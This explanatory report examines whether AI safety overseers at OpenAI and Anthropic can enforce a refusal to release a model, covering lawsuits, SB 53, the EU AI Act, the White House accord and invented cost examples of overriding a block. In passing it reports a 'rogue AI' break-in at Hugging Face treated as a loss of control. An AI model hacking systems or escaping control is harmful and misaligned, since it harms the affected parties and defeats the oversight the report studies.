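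OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the attorney general (spokesperson quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's allegations remain unproven.

The suit's two grounds are unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither ground depends on the restructuring agreement, so the attorney general could bring similar claims against a developer that has no nonprofit parent. California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each unfair competition violation. The total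 would depend on how the court counts violations. A million violations, for example, would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion.

A case about an ignored refusal could move faster, because the main evidence would be a written decision by the SSC and a launch that contradicted it. The attorney general could ask for a temporary order without first spending months reconstructing what happened. Because California has named the nonprofit as a defendant before, its directors also have a reason to enforce the committee's decisions themselves.

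### Anthropic's trustees and stockholders

Anthropic can enforce the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues, who helped to draft the agreement, do not say how much or how long. These rights let Anthropic and its investors challenge trustees who misuse the trust, but they do little to enforce a blocked release because they don't help trustees whom management has ignored.

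The trustees have rights of their own as holders of the special share that elects most of the board. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they had chosen, they could use the Court of Chancery's fast procedure. They would have a weaker case if management launched a model after the trustees had refused to approve a Risk Report that relied heavily on marginal risk. Their right to approve such a report comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. Unless a binding agreement with the trust also grants that right, the trustees would probably have no legal basis to sue.

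A vote by Anthropic's board is easier to enforce because the board employs the chief executive. If he launched a model against a board resolution, the directors could dismiss him and have the model switched off.

Stockholders can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the PBC's shares. If the PBC is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

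Anthropic's stock market listing therefore greatly widened the group who can sue. A rich individual, or a charity worried about AI, could buy $2 million of its stock. OpenAI's PBC was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, so 2% would have cost about $10 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft easily meet that threshold, but few others could. Anthropic's trust almost certainly can't meet the threshold by itself, because it holds one share, which Anthropic says has no economic rights.

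Winning such a suit would be difficult. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A board that had read the test results and discussed them for an afternoon would probably be protected, even if its conclusion was reckless. The suit could also take more than a year, and the model might be obsolete by then.

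The PBC form is more useful to directors whose investors sue them for blocking a release. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's board, which in his view could not have turned down Musk's very high offer just because it distrusted him. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest in who ran the site.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a stated purpose of benefiting humanity, but an ordinary person can't sue to enforce either company's purpose. Under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Charity law leaves enforcement mostly to the attorney general. If every intended beneficiary could sue, a charity for all humanity could face eight billion potential plaintiffs, many of whom would disagree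 about what its mission required.

This rule suits a food bank better than a charity whose mistakes could harm people all over the world, because those people then depend on one or two state officials with limited staff and other priorities. Outsiders can ask those officials to act. For example, a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation urged California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, but may refuse.

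People injured by a model can bring ordinary legal claims for their own losses, but those claims come after the harm. Under California's unfair competition law, for instance, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. Someone who merely fears that an upcoming model could help a terrorist would usually have no case.

### Rules that apply from outside

Governments have begun to give developers' own safety procedures some legal weight. Of the four main sets of rules, only the European Union's includes a clear power to keep a model off the market.

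| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
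| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December | Companies promise internal monitoring, audits and board review | None |

#### California and New York

SB 53 lets developers design their own risk practices and gives government bodies a role in checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, but only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

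SB 53 could therefore make a company's promise to consult an overseer legally binding, if the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so the law probably doesn't cover the trust's vote on Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* forbids a release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and a refusal by the SSC would be good evidence that the risk was unacceptable. But the framework leaves that judgement to management, so the attorney general would still have to show that management had broken the rules and not just disagreed with the committee.

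The maximum penalty of $1 million is too small by itself to deter a major launch. Legislators cut it from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. By comparison, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with a single chip supplier. Bad publicity and an official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

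Outsiders can accuse a company of a violation but can't take it to court. In an early example, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Employees have somewhat more protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks who report certain dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. These employees can sue, though Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, notes that they can win only injunctions and lawyers' fees. An employee who knew that management had ignored a refusal might be the attorney general's best source. The protection does not cover contractors or disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, the group at the centre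 of OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. California therefore sued under older laws that are not specific to AI.

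A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the act close to SB 53. The New York law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

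#### The European Union

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer promises to release a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

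The company makes the first judgement, as in California, but the Commission can disagree. It can demand information, evaluate the model, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. These powers also apply to developers that have not signed the code. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, enough to affect a launch decision.

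However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would probably act after the launch, and its procedure could take weeks or months. It also has no power over releases outside the EU. An overseer at OpenAI or Anthropic can't order the Commission to enforce a refusal, but it could provide the evidence that persuades the Commission to intervene.

#### The White House accord

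OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Nobody can sue to enforce it, which fits the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Each company has since agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

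None of this lets an auditor or a committee stop a release. It could still make a refusal easier to enforce, especially if the auditor reports directly to the board committee and keeps a record of what management knew before launch, which an attorney general could use in court. A company that publicly promised an audit and then misled people about it might also face a claim for deception, even though the promise was voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

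## When a refusal survives commercial pressure

A court can only enforce a refusal that somebody is still willing to defend. Sceptics expect overseers to give way long before a dispute reaches a judge. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Blocking a valuable model costs staff, investors and suppliers a great deal.
2. The company can't run without them.
3. They can leave, withhold money or press for new overseers.
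4. So a body that blocks something valuable will give in or be replaced.

This argument fits what happened at OpenAI in November 2023 well, although the board lost a fight over a dismissal rather than a release. But each of the first three premises is only sometimes true, and the conclusion omits one way an overseer can lose.

### How profit displaces a mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how it happens. A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly commitment, such as keeping pollution low. Many shareholders would prefer to keep the commitment, but each owns too little of the company to affect the outcome, so they sell. Directors expect this and drop the commitment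 themselves to keep the bidder away. They also tend to believe, wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximise profit.

Nobody can take control of OpenAI or Anthropic just by buying shares. The chapter argues that the two companies should have worried more about their employees and commercial partners. Both pay their staff partly in equity, and OpenAI also gave Microsoft a share of future profits. The chapter calls these employees and partners "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and also provide something the company can't easily replace. An engineer on a plain salary mostly wants a stable employer, but one whose shares could make them rich has a reason to favour a risky launch. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to at least $80 billion between two employee share sales about a year apart.

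Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Tallarita still doubts that investors will provide the enormous sums AI developers need without getting some control in return (Tallarita 2024).

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) suggests that under the charter Anthropic had before its listing, the trust's directors could have had a board majority and still been unable to pass a resolution stopping a product launch. For certain matters, the board might have needed the votes of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. The trust's four directors out of seven were only 57%. An unpublished agreement listed these matters, which may or may not have included product launches.

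This scholarship explains the sources of commercial pressure better than it shows how often that pressure prevails. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls its own account of OpenAI's crisis speculative, and the theory is hard to test because very few companies have overseers of this kind.

### Short delays and long ones

The first premise is weak for short delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced the delay in November 2026. Investors may have thought that an accident would cost them more than a six-week wait, or that only a strong company could afford to wait. The jump shows that a delay need not start a panic, but one share-price movement is thin evidence, especially since management chose this delay itself and investors had no reason to fear a fight over who ran the company.

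A refusal to release a model is easier for its developer to accept if the developer can still use the model internally, because it loses sales but still gets help with its code and research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which its researchers were already using heavily.

A long block is harder to sustain than a short one, because developers have planned their spending around a steady supply of better models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before its listing. Anthropic could still pay its bills if it missed one launch, but it would probably struggle to if it stopped launching better models altogether.

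### Four weeks or a year: an invented example

Suppose an overseer blocks a new model (all figures here are invented). If no rival is about to release a similar model, the company loses $50 million in profit for every week it waits. If a rival will release one in two weeks, the company loses $50 million a week until then and $300 million a week afterwards, as customers switch. Forcing the overseer out would cost the company $2 billion through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and the departure of staff who agreed with the block. The model will be obsolete in a year, so an indefinite block amounts to 52 weeks.

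| | Loss from a four-week delay | Loss from an indefinite block | Length at which the loss reaches $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $200 million | $2.6 billion | 40 weeks |
| Rival releases after two weeks | $700 million | $15.1 billion | Just over 8 weeks |

The company has no financial reason to fight a four-week delay, whether or not it has a rival. It has a reason to override an indefinite block even without a rival, though the gain is fairly small. If it has a rival, a nine-week block is already expensive enough to make an override worthwhile.

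The pressure to override a block depends on how much longer executives expect it to last, since an override can't recover the weeks they have already lost. If the overseer announces an indefinite block, that pressure begins on the first day. An overseer who asks for four weeks at a time faces less pressure, because each extension costs at most $1.2 billion even with the rival's model on sale, and an override costs more. This stops working once executives no longer believe that the current extension is the last.

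Whether a refusal survives depends as much on the cost of overriding it as on the cost of waiting. If a friendly board could quietly replace the overseer for $500 million, executives would have a reason to resist even a four-week delay when a rival was about to launch. If a regulator's likely response raised that cost to $10 billion, the overseer could hold out for about 35 weeks against the same rival, or for the whole year if there were no rival.

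Doubt about whether an override would succeed also helps the overseer. If an override has an even chance of success and costs $2 billion whether or not it works, attempting it is only financially worthwhile if the block would cost more than $4 billion. With a rival in the market, the block would have to last 15 weeks to cost that much, rather than the eight weeks that would justify an override certain to succeed.

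A real company could not put such exact numbers on all this, and the person deciding might care more about keeping their job than about the company's losses. The sums also leave out anyone the model might harm, which is why the company needed an overseer.

The rival makes the block less useful as well as more expensive. Fried and Reiter point out that as other developers catch up with OpenAI, the public gains less from holding OpenAI back. They also expect companies without such overseers to rush into any profitable business that an overseen company gives up. A block could still do some good after the rival's launch, for instance if the blocked model has weaker safeguards than the rival's and would have been easier for attackers to misuse. But it will be harder to persuade staff that they are giving up money for a good reason.

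### Who can walk away

The second and third premises treat staff, investors and suppliers alike, but they have very different kinds of leverage.

Shareholders can't demand their money back from the company. They can only sell their shares to someone else, which hurts the company mainly when it needs to raise more money. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could probably withstand a low share price for quite a while. A lower price would still hurt the staff, who own shares, and make recruiting harder.

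The founders' votes also protect Anthropic's board from investors who dislike a delay. Those votes protect the trust only while the founders at least tolerate it. If the founders want the launch, the trustees will lose that protection and face pressure from the founders.

Staff pose a greater threat to an overseer. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI's directors may hesitate to hold back its technology because key engineers could take the abandoned projects to other companies or start their own. This argument is more convincing for a cancelled line of research than for a late product. The company owns the blocked model and its code, so a team that left would need months and a great deal of computing power to build another. Few people would leave over a four-week delay, but more might if the overseer seemed likely to block everything they made.

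An overseer who gives reasons for a refusal also has a better chance of persuading staff. Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as how a model helps someone make a pathogen, but the overseer can usually explain which kind of test the model failed and what would lift the block. Going public is risky because a weak explanation could unite staff against the overseer. If the explanation is good, anyone who wants to replace the overseer has to explain publicly why the evidence doesn't matter.

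Changing how the company pays its staff might also help. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But the chapter notes that safety is hard to measure, and that whoever measured it would have a lot of influence over people's pay. It also cites research finding that executives nearly always meet social and environmental targets, which suggests that companies set them too low. A bonus paid after three years also can't reflect harm that appears in the tenth.

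A company depends most on its main supplier of computing power. The chapter cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. However, the supplier would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment, so it has little reason to do this over a short delay. The threat is more believable if the supplier can hire the developer's staff and sell a similar model itself. Having several suppliers would reduce this leverage, but removing a supplier's votes would not.

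### The overseer who doesn't give in

A company can also find a way around an overseer that stays in place and stands by its refusal. Fried and Reiter's example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel, saying that sales there were inconsistent with the mission. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

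The directors had a right to refuse but did not control the assets, and Unilever used them to defeat the refusal. An AI developer could do the same by licensing the blocked model to a partner or releasing it through another company in the group. An approval right that covers only the developer's own launches would not prevent this.

Fried and Reiter argue that overseers who don't answer to investors can do too much, although the usual criticism is that they will do too little. Such overseers can harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter think happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. A board that blocks a harmless model, for example, wastes money and makes staff less willing to accept the next refusal.

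But their evidence is limited. They know of only three companies with overseers of this kind, and one is an ice cream company rather than an AI developer. Their account of OpenAI also assumes that the directors acted at least partly for safety reasons, which WilmerHale's review did not support. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they describe, though they disclose this.

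Regulators can make it more expensive to defy or replace an overseer, as the example with a $10 billion override suggests. Fried and Reiter doubted in May 2026 that the attorneys general had the will, the means or the political clout to protect the public's interest in OpenAI. California's lawsuit in November has at least shown that the state has the will. But regulators can also relax their terms, so a company that can't afford to break a promise may still be able to renegotiate it. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a good price, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

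### The case for these structures

Investors bought shares in Anthropic's listing knowing that they would have less than half the general vote and that a trust would elect most of the board. This is the best evidence that investors don't always want control, and it makes Tallarita's claim that money comes with control rights look too strong, at least for a company that so many people want to own. But the buyers may have expected the trust not to intervene. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the share price does not yet reflect the possibility that the trust will block an important model, and investors may be shocked the first time it does.

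Defenders can also point to companies that foundations own or control, which are fairly common in parts of Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research finding that these companies are reasonably profitable and may keep to a mission better. The structure seems to work better when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the company's managers. On that point, Anthropic's trust is better designed than OpenAI's nonprofit, which shares most of its directors with the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in such a position.

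Fried and Reiter reply that the familiar examples don't involve the hard case, where the mission conflicts with investors' interests. The mission of the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for instance, mostly matches what investors want, but an AI developer's mission may require it to give up its most valuable product.

They are kinder to Anthropic than to OpenAI because a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can abolish the trust. They think this "kill switch" will discourage the trust's directors from acting unreasonably. They don't expect shareholders to use it when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. That is plausible when the danger is obvious, but in most disputes over a release, people will disagree about whether the danger is real, and shareholders will be judging with their own money at stake. The better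 protection is the 85% majority shareholders would need, which would be very hard to assemble during an argument over one model.

Tallarita doesn't think shielding a board from investors is enough, because somebody still has to make sure the board keeps to the mission. A contract alone can't do this, since nobody can specify in advance how directors should weigh safety against profit in every situation. Tallarita would give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it, but concedes that designing such an incentive may be impossible. Board Agenda (2023) quotes an earlier article by Tallarita that concludes corporate governance can help for a while but can't replace government in dealing with catastrophic risks.

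### What an unused veto proves

As with the SSC, outsiders can't tell whether an unused veto deters bad launches or has no force. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, notes in teaching slides that Anthropic's trust "has never been stress-tested" (Gadinis (2026)). That is true, but we still don't know whether it would hold up under pressure.

A longer quiet period does little to show whether a veto is real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a veto is equally likely to be real or empty. If it is real, a year passes without public conflict 90% of the time, because managers avoid provoking it. If it is empty, that happens 95% of the time, because its holders hardly ever object. After five quiet years, the chance that the veto is real falls only from 50% to about 43%.

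Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. Judging by the public record in 2020, the arrangement would have seemed to work well, but no one could have told from that record who would win a public dispute.

The public record is also biased toward open conflict. Newspapers report open disputes between a board and its company, but an overseer who quietly wins or quietly gives in leaves very little trace. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that these companies don't have to make much public, so it is hard to know how well they are governed. The SSC's two formal requests for delay do provide some evidence.

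Managers' efforts to weaken an overseer may be a better clue to whether its power is real. People don't usually use their time and influence to limit a power they think has no effect. OpenAI's attempt in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control suggests it expected that control to get in the way. Anthropic's special approval rule for the trust's fourth director suggests somebody there took the prospect of a trust majority seriously. But a company might also remove a harmless body just to reassure investors or simplify its paperwork.

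### Conditions for holding out

An overseer's block is most likely to hold if it is short and ends when the company meets a stated condition, such as passing a particular test. Management can then work on passing the test instead of trying to remove the overseer. The company also needs enough cash to wait, which the largest developers currently have.

An overseer can block a release for several months only if some senior staff believe its reasons and someone can run the company if the chief executive won't cooperate. It should check both conditions before announcing anything. Its right to refuse also has to cover partners and related companies, or management can bypass it, as Unilever did.

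Replacing the overseer should take longer than a dispute over a release is likely to last, and should require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the launch. Founders may want to launch, so their votes aren't a reliable safeguard. An attorney general is a better choice, provided the office learns of the dispute in time and doesn't agree to weaken the rules.

An indefinite block on a very valuable model is unlikely to last if rivals can release something similar. In the invented example, the rival accounts for $12.5 billion of the $15.1 billion loss, so a rule that held back every developer would remove most of the pressure. Ortutay reports that Amodei has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. An American law like this would not bind developers in China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University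 suggested to the Associated Press that competition from open Chinese models could lead American companies to rethink some of their safeguards. To keep a dangerous model off the market for good, an overseer would therefore need foreign rivals to accept the same limit, or to be too far behind for customers to switch.
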